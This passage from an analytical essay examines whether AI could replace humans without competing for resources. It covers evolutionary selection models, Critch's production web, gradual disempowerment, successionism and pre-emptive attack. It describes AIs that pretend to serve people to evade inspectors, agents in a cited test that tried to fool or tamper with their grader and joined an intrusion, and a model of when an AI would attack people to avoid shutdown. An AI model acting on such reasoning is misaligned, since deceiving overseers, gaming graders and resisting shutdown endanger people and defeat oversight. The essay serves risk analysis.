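A fairly small reward may remedy this. So far, people have given AIs only repairs. If they also gave aligned instances a reward worth 10 percent of normal earnings, those instances would lose nothing overall by helping, and natural selection would favour entirely aligned lineages. If people misjudged one instance in ten, the reward would have to be 12.5 percent. Somebody would still have to check the instances, and everyone might benefit from the checking whether or not they helped to pay for it. Lo and Zhao show that if people inherit the habit of checking and its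 benefits are shared equally, natural selection eliminates the habit. In practice, governments could pay for inspectors out of taxes.

Chance can also decide the outcome. In one set of 1,000 simulations, people could restore more AIs as their own numbers grew. All of the simulations began the same way, but humans secured their survival within ten generations in only 52 percent of them. In one simulation where they did, AI suffered five failures in the first human generation, and in one where they did not, it suffered one. Failures helped people by slowing AI's growth until there were enough humans for their help in restoring AIs to matter.

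Natural selection could take a long time to produce these results. In three examples that Lo and Zhao simulated, the median time for AI to get close to the favoured share was between 12 and 45 human generations, or at least 300 years. People and AIs would make many deliberate choices in that time, and those choices could easily matter more than natural selection.

### A model of mutual benefit

In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) begins by assuming that people and AI help each other, as bees and flowers do. Biologists call this mutualism. The simulations track how well people are doing, how developed AI is, how effective governance is and how much conflict there is. People and AI each benefit when the other does well, but an imbalance between them creates conflict, which governance can reduce.

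Chakraborty ran the model from 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance. People and AI ended up coexisting in 52.5 percent of these runs, and AI came to dominate in 40.5 percent. In the remaining 7 percent, they settled into a relationship that benefited them little. AI was more likely to dominate the more developed it was at the start. Stronger initial governance made much less difference.

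These percentages depend on the range of starting points used, so they are not probabilities. Chakraborty describes the simulations as tests of a simplified model, not measurements of real societies. Chakraborty also proves that people and AI will always reach the same stable state if self-limitation and governance are strong enough compared with the mutual benefits. That result cannot apply to these simulations, because they end in several different ways.

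In both Chakraborty's model and Lo and Zhao's, the outcome can be bad for people even without a fixed stock of resources. In Chakraborty's model, this can happen even when AI and people benefit each other, if AI benefits much more than people do.

### How AI differs from a species

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour AIs that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power, even if no one intends this result. AIs with these traits would spread more than others, just as selfish species usually do better than species that make sacrifices for other species.

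Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that AI evolution could be more like domestication. People bred friendly, obedient dogs from wolves, which had evolved to serve their own interests. The more control intelligent planners have over which AIs survive, the less reason there is to expect selfish ones. Boudry still takes natural selection seriously as a danger, writing in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that it is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures and works just as well in computers.

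In the Lotka–Volterra equations, machines multiply whenever they can. Today, though, companies decide how many AIs to run, just as farmers decided how many horses to breed. In the example where each machine lowers the human population by 0.3 units, that population settles at $100 - 0.3M$. If owners stopped at 200 machines rather than 400, 40 units of humans would survive instead of none. But an owner receives the profit from an extra machine while everyone shares the harm, so competing owners might build all 400.

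AIs also change in ways that animals cannot. Some animals teach their young, but no animal is born with the skills its parents learned. AI can inherit acquired skills and improve by design, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary explains. A company can copy an improvement to millions of instances at once. This could help AI displace people faster than one species displaces another. It could also help people, because engineers could reduce the machines' demands on humans faster than any species can reduce its demands on a competitor. If they redesigned every machine to take 0.2 units from humans instead of 0.3, the human population would settle at 25 units instead of dying out.

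Much therefore depends on who controls the copying. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose which AIs reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AIs reproduce in an open environment and nobody chooses. They think AI could start to evolve in this way soon, and they want people to keep complete control over its reproduction. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, they expect an AI that copied itself efficiently to eventually take resources vital to human survival. That is plausible if the AI needs what people need, but it depends on how much those needs overlap and how numerous the AIs become, as the table of humans and machines shows.

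Breeders can also select for the wrong trait. Lo and Zhao consider an AI with three options. Serving people honestly slows its growth by 10 percent, pretending to serve them slows it by 15 percent, and escaping their control slows it by 20 percent. Inspectors misjudge one in ten AIs that are honest or openly self-directed. If inspectors cut growth by 30 percent for any AI that seems self-directed, honest AIs grow fastest. If they cut it by 90 percent, pretenders grow fastest, because inspectors sometimes punish honest AIs by mistake but never catch a pretender.

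Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system grading them. About 700 helped break into the computers of another company, Hugging Face.

Even if breeding succeeds, its results may not last once people stop controlling which AIs multiply. Suppose helping people reduces an AI's growth by 5 percent in each cycle, there are 50 cycles in a human generation, and people treat helpful and unhelpful AIs alike. If failures are rare, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed AIs would fall by about 92 percent in that generation.

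## Ways of replacing humans that need no contest for resources

The foxes of Santa Cruz Island nearly died out although the pigs took none of their food. AI might likewise replace people without taking any of their land or energy. Automated industry could poison the environment, or an AI could kill people to stop them from switching it off. Governments and companies could stop depending on people, or people could decide to make way for machines. If any of these could happen, step 2 of the optimistic argument, that AI replaces humans only by taking what they need, is doubtful.

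The routes lead to different kinds of replacement. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that showing how AI could cause a disaster is much easier than showing how it could cause extinction. People live in many places and circumstances, so an argument that humanity will go extinct has to explain why no group survives. An argument that people will permanently lose control does not have to explain this, because they could lose control and still live in comfort.

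### Harm as a by-product

Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AIs harm people but do not explain how. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, offers one explanation in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021). He imagines software that manages companies better than human managers do. Companies that adopt it make deals faster, and the others fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other and with robot factories, until they can sustain themselves together without anyone else. Critch calls this network the "production web".

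At first, people benefit. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can easily prove in court that the companies are doing harm. Regulators cannot keep up with the companies' dealings. By the time people realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

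No company has to want anyone dead for this to happen. The story ends the same way if engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or if banks automate themselves to keep pace, because companies are still competing to produce more. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Shutting down one company in the production web might make as little difference.

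Whether this is a contest for resources depends on what happens to the farmland. If the companies cover it with factories, they are competing with farmers for land. If chemicals from their factories poison it, they aren't competing for it, because the companies would be no worse off if the farmland had never existed. Only the poisoning is a counterexample to step 2.

Oxygen is the least convincing of Critch's examples. The geochemist Wallace Broecker calculated in 1970 that burning all known fossil fuel reserves would use less than 3 percent of the oxygen in the air. Toxic chemicals, a hotter climate or waste heat would be more plausible causes of death. In his reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano thought it much more plausible that rapid industrial growth would ruin the Earth's climate as a by-product than that people would die because of a Dyson sphere.

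People have dealt with dangerous by-products before. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and have since ended almost all production of them. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so companies had less to gain by moving there. A similar treaty might help in the version of Critch's story where countries with strict rules lose business to countries with lax ones. But governments in Critch's story couldn't just order owners to close their factories, as they could in 1987, and would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

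Competition might also work more slowly than the story suggests. Suppose a company that dumps its waste grows by 10 percent a year, while one that cleans up grows by 9 percent. The polluter would take 76 years to double its size relative to its rival. If AI made both companies grow ten times as fast, this would take less than 14 years. One reader of Critch's post objected to its assumption that companies always make the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, the reader argued, and customers may turn against them. Slower competition would give people more time, but perhaps not much more if the economy were doubling every year.

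*My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) puts the chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI at about 85 percent. Critch attributes 35 percentage points to people losing control of one of the first AGIs, and the other 50 to what he calls industrial dehumanization, in which industries that can sustain themselves without people gradually take over the economy. These percentages are personal forecasts, not the output of a model. He expects the last survivors of industrial dehumanization to die between 2040 and 2050, from pollution, resource depletion, war or a mixture of these. So by his account, some of the 50 points involve resources running out.

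Critch wants people to protect industries that serve humans and not machines, such as healthcare, farming and education, and to keep those industries politically powerful. When a reader of the essay asked how people could keep protecting them without economic, political or military power, Critch answered that they could not, and that people must keep some power over machines to avoid extinction.

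The same reader doubted that such a slow process would ever kill anyone, because technology that can run an economy without people could first kill everyone quickly, through an accident or a deliberate attack. Critch agreed that a quick loss of control was the more likely cause if everyone died by 2035, but he was also counting deaths up to 2050. The objection makes industrial dehumanization a less likely cause of extinction, but it does not support step 2, because an accident or an attack need not involve a contest for resources either.

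### Pre-emption

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an AI with almost any goal has some reason to avoid being shut down, since even a robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so if somebody switches it off. A capable enough AI might therefore attack people to keep them from shutting it down, even if it wanted nothing they had. Soares adds that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be strong enough to threaten the first.

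A simple model shows when an attack would make sense. Suppose an AI will get everything it wants unless somebody stops it. If it leaves people alone, they stop it with probability $q$. If it attacks them, it loses with probability $\ell$, and otherwise it is safe. Suppose also that fighting destroys nothing the AI values. It then does better by attacking if

$$\ell < q.$$

The amount of land or energy in the world does not appear in this condition. The table gives three examples.

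| Strength of the AI | Chance that it loses a war | Chance that people stop it if it leaves them alone | Change in its chance of success if it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 30% | Falls by 30 points |
| Strong | 5% | 20% | Rises by 15 points |
| Overwhelming | Almost zero | One in a billion | Rises by at most one in a billion |

The strong AI is the most dangerous, because it can probably win but still has something to fear. The last row reflects Christiano's argument, against Soares, that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion by spending less than a trillionth of its resources. Christiano thought killing people to win a conflict was much more plausible for a weaker AI.

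*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) also models a game in which people choose whether to trust an AGI or try to shut it down first, and the AGI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. Let $\Delta$ be the value of confrontation to the AGI minus the value of avoiding it. If $\Delta$ is negative and people trust the AGI, it cooperates. If $\Delta$ is positive, the only equilibrium is one in which people try to shut it down and it fights.

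Fear can change the sign of $\Delta$. Suppose the AGI has a 5 percent chance of losing a war and thinks people have a 3 percent chance of stopping it if it doesn't attack. It leaves them alone. If people become alarmed and it raises that estimate to 10 percent, it attacks. Schelling described a similar danger in *The Strategy of Conflict*, where a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar. Both may want the burglar to just leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

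*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that a related model, whose only options are attack and surrender, is too static, because people and AI would deal with each other repeatedly and people could show they were willing to cooperate while the AI was still developing. This is a good objection to any model with a single turn. But the paper also says that current AI development does not meet the conditions for stable cooperation. Even developers cannot tell what an AI values, and AIs have no reason to believe people care about their welfare and no way to respond when people break an agreement.

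An AI that feared people could disarm and watch them instead of killing them, which would end human control but not humanity. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than building a monitoring system that could catch every attempt to make a rival AI. Another participant in the discussion replied that several superintelligent police officers for every human would need few resources compared with keeping that human alive. So resources may still affect whether people survive, because an AI with energy to spare can guard them, while one short of energy has another reason to kill them.

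Soares's worry about rivals also involves resources indirectly. A second superintelligence might threaten the first because it wanted the same galaxies. People would then die because of a contest between two AIs, even though humanity was not competing with either.

### Loss of influence

Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to listen less to their citizens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could make every government more like this. States need people to pay taxes, serve in armies and staff offices, and companies need them as workers and customers. In the United States, wages and other pay for labour make up about 60 percent of the economy, and consumer spending about 70 percent. The paper argues that this dependence protects people's interests at least as much as voting and choosing what to buy. If AI did all the work,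 this protection would disappear even if no AI tried to seize power.

In the milder outcome the paper describes, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in decisions. In the more extreme one, they cannot meet their basic needs or resist a government that has no use for them. The table shows which steps need competition for resources and which do not.

| Step | Does it need competition for resources? |
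|---|---|
| Companies replace workers with AI | No |
| AIs produce most culture, and increasingly produce it for each other | No |
| States stop needing people's taxes, soldiers and officials | No |
| AI-run police prevent protest and revolution | No |
| AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials | Yes |
| Markets stop supplying things that people need | Not always |
| People die out because they cannot support themselves | Usually |

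People could therefore lose control without any contest for land or energy. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could lead to extinction because people need "substantial resources in global terms", so the extinction they envisage would result mostly from the kind of competition that Moravec described.

Markets could also stop supplying people even when nothing is scarce. Suppose an insulin factory costs $100 million a year to run, however much it makes. A million customers can keep it open by paying $100 a year each. If only 10,000 of them still have an income, each would have to pay $10,000. The factory may then close, even though its materials are plentiful and nobody else wants them.

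One remedy is for the state to tax AI and pay everyone an income, as in Moravec's retirement plan. Kulveit and colleagues object that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. People could still vote, but a government with automated police would lose little by ignoring the result.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, argues that the economic part of this story leaves out who owns the machines. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AIs earned wages, people could tax them heavily. Power would end up with a small number of people rather than with AI. According to the essay, it is hard to see how the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would lose control as well, since they could ask truthful AIs for warnings and there would be few enough of them to coordinate. Its rough guess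 is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, answered the point about ownership in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He said that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings likewise lost their absolute power and became figureheads.

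These examples show that owning the old sources of wealth is not enough when a new one grows faster. If people started with 99 percent of all wealth, growing by 5 percent a year, and AIs started with 1 percent, growing by 20 percent, AIs would own more than half after about 35 years. But aristocrats could buy shares in railways, and people could own the fast-growing AI companies. The calculation holds only if AIs keep what they earn. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* sees no reason why competition would force owners to let them, though the property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would allow AIs to keep their earnings.

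The essay also gives the most convincing version of the paper's argument that it can. In it, about 20 leading companies sell AIs that flatter their users and have some aims of their own. Customers like these AIs and come to believe that nothing is wrong with an AI pursuing its own projects. People who object use AI less and start fewer companies, so they control less and less of the economy. The AIs don't need to seek power in this version, but they do have to be somewhat misaligned and stay that way for years while other AIs work on fixing the problem.

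*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests how replacement might begin. People will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AIs working alone. If these teams win business even though their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people still appear to be doing it.

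A different criticism is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, says that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, so in its account society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organise for and against AI long before it can do everything, and thinks fear of its arrival could cause upheaval. His argument makes a smooth decline seem unlikely, though he does not claim that the opposition would win. People would have their best chance early on, while companies still needed workers who could strike and states still needed soldiers who could refuse orders.

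### Choice

People might also give up their place willingly. They could have too few children to replace themselves, turn themselves into machines, or hand the world over to AI because they think AI deserves it.

Kulveit and colleagues note that some people already have AI romantic partners and that a growing number describe chatbots as close friends. In a 2025 survey, Brian Willoughby and colleagues at Brigham Young University found that 19 percent of American adults had chatted with an AI that simulates a romantic partner. The figure was 31 percent among young men and 23 percent among young women.

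This is weak evidence about birth rates. The survey did not measure whether chatbot users went on to have fewer children. Trying a chatbot once is very different from giving up on finding a partner, and lonely people may be more likely to try one. AI companions might speed up the decline in birth rates, but they did not start it. The world average has dropped from about 5 children per woman in the 1960s to between 2 and 2.5, and South Korea's rate fell below 1 in 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT.

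People might have fewer children because they prefer the company of AI, which would involve no competition for resources. They might also have fewer because data centres have made housing and energy too expensive, as Korinek and Stiglitz suggested could happen, and in that case competition for resources would be the cause. Birth statistics alone could not show which had happened.

Low birth rates could greatly reduce the human population, but they would cause extinction only if almost every group had them. Suppose 99.9 percent of people have one child per couple, the other 0.1 percent have four, and children follow their parents' example. A population of 8 billion would fall to about 500 million after five generations. After ten, it would be back above 8 billion, and nearly everyone would be descended from the 0.1 percent. Groups with large families do exist, such as the Amish, but the recovery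 would require AI to leave them enough land.

Merging with machines is harder to classify. One reader of Critch's 2024 essay expects a short period of cyborgs, after which digital copies of human minds would take over. If a copy is the same person as the original, everyone could move into computers and nobody would be lost. If it is not, humanity would have chosen to die out by making that move. The reader expects most people to stay as they are and live at the mercy of the digital minds and AI, which for them would be a loss of control.

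Digital people would also face competition. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy of copied minds where competition favours short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people.

Some people would welcome machines as successors. Moravec called future robots our "mind children", and Sutton argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession by AI instead of resisting it. Critch calls the willingness to accept human extinction for this reason "successionism". He estimates from conversations with hundreds of colleagues that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, feel this way. Those conversations were not a survey, and people who express this view may not be willing to act on it.

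Critch rejects sacrificing humanity for a better future as "unnecessarily disloyal". Yudkowsky and Soares are more sympathetic to the idea of successors. In an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they count themselves among people who think of machines that feel and dream as humanity's children and would hate to see anyone enslave them. They still want to stop the development of superintelligence, because they do not expect the AIs that companies are on course to build to share the values that would make them worthy successors.

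If a few developers chose extinction for everyone, they would be imposing it on the rest of humanity, and a successionist could make that choice even if resources were plentiful. Critch expects between 1 and 10 percent of people to tolerate the end of the human economy and to gain power by helping to bring it about. Another reader of his essay replied that the people who hold most economic and political power would strongly oppose human extinction. The reader thought the hard part would be getting them to agree that it was coming and on how to prevent it, and that AI might help with both. The reply seems right as long as those people still have power when they find out.

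### Whether air, safety and influence are resources

Someone who thinks AI can replace humans only by competing for resources could reply that these routes are forms of competition too. Polluters take clean air, an AI that attacks people takes their safety, and a state that ignores its citizens takes their influence. Even Critch describes the farmland, water and oxygen in his story as "resources".

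The reply works quite well for air. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that a right to give off smoke is an input to production, much like a right to use land. A factory uses the air to carry away its waste, and its neighbours breathe the same air. Air can absorb only so much waste before it becomes dangerous, so the factory and its neighbours are competing for something finite and rival, even though the factory doesn't need the air for breathing. Critch's production web may therefore be consistent with step 2 after all.

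But this defense weakens the optimist's argument. According to Step 4, production enlarges the total, but here it uses up the air's capacity to absorb waste. Companies can reduce the damage by using cleaner methods, but they don't add to the supply of clean air by producing more goods.

Safety is much less like a resource, because there is no fixed amount of it for people and AI to divide. When each side prepares to attack, both are in more danger than they would be if each could prove that it would not. An AI that kills people out of fear does not do so because it lacks something a factory could supply.

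Influence has a fixed total if we measure it in shares. If AIs make 90 percent of a country's decisions, people make the other 10 percent, and economic growth can't raise the total above 100 percent. On this definition, step 4 is false for influence, so the optimist should not want to count it as a resource. A fixed total also doesn't make the relationship zero-sum, since patients give up influence when they let a surgeon decide how to operate and are usually better off for it.

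If we count anything people lose when AI replaces them as a resource, Step 2 becomes true by definition, and no event could count against it. Saying that people die only because their hearts stop is also true in a sense, but it does not help a doctor decide whether to treat an infection or stop the bleeding.

A more useful test is whether a larger supply would have prevented the outcome. If the Earth had ten times as much air, the same amount of pollution would be much less harmful. Ten times as much farmland would have saved the tenant farmer from eviction, at least until demand for solar panels grew to match. But ten times as much land and energy would not make an AI less afraid of being switched off, restore citizens' influence over a state that does not need them, or make people want more children. By this test, the production web can involve a contest for resources, while fear, lost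 influence and free choice do not.

A narrower version of the claim holds. If AI gets things only by buying them, does not otherwise harm people, and leaves them free to work for themselves and each other, it cannot make them too poor to live unless something they need is in limited supply. Korinek's model without a fixed factor supports this.

Even this claim depends on a small human economy being as efficient as a large one. If richer people buy everything from AIs, everyone else may be too few to keep an insulin factory open, and some of them could die even though no resource had run out.
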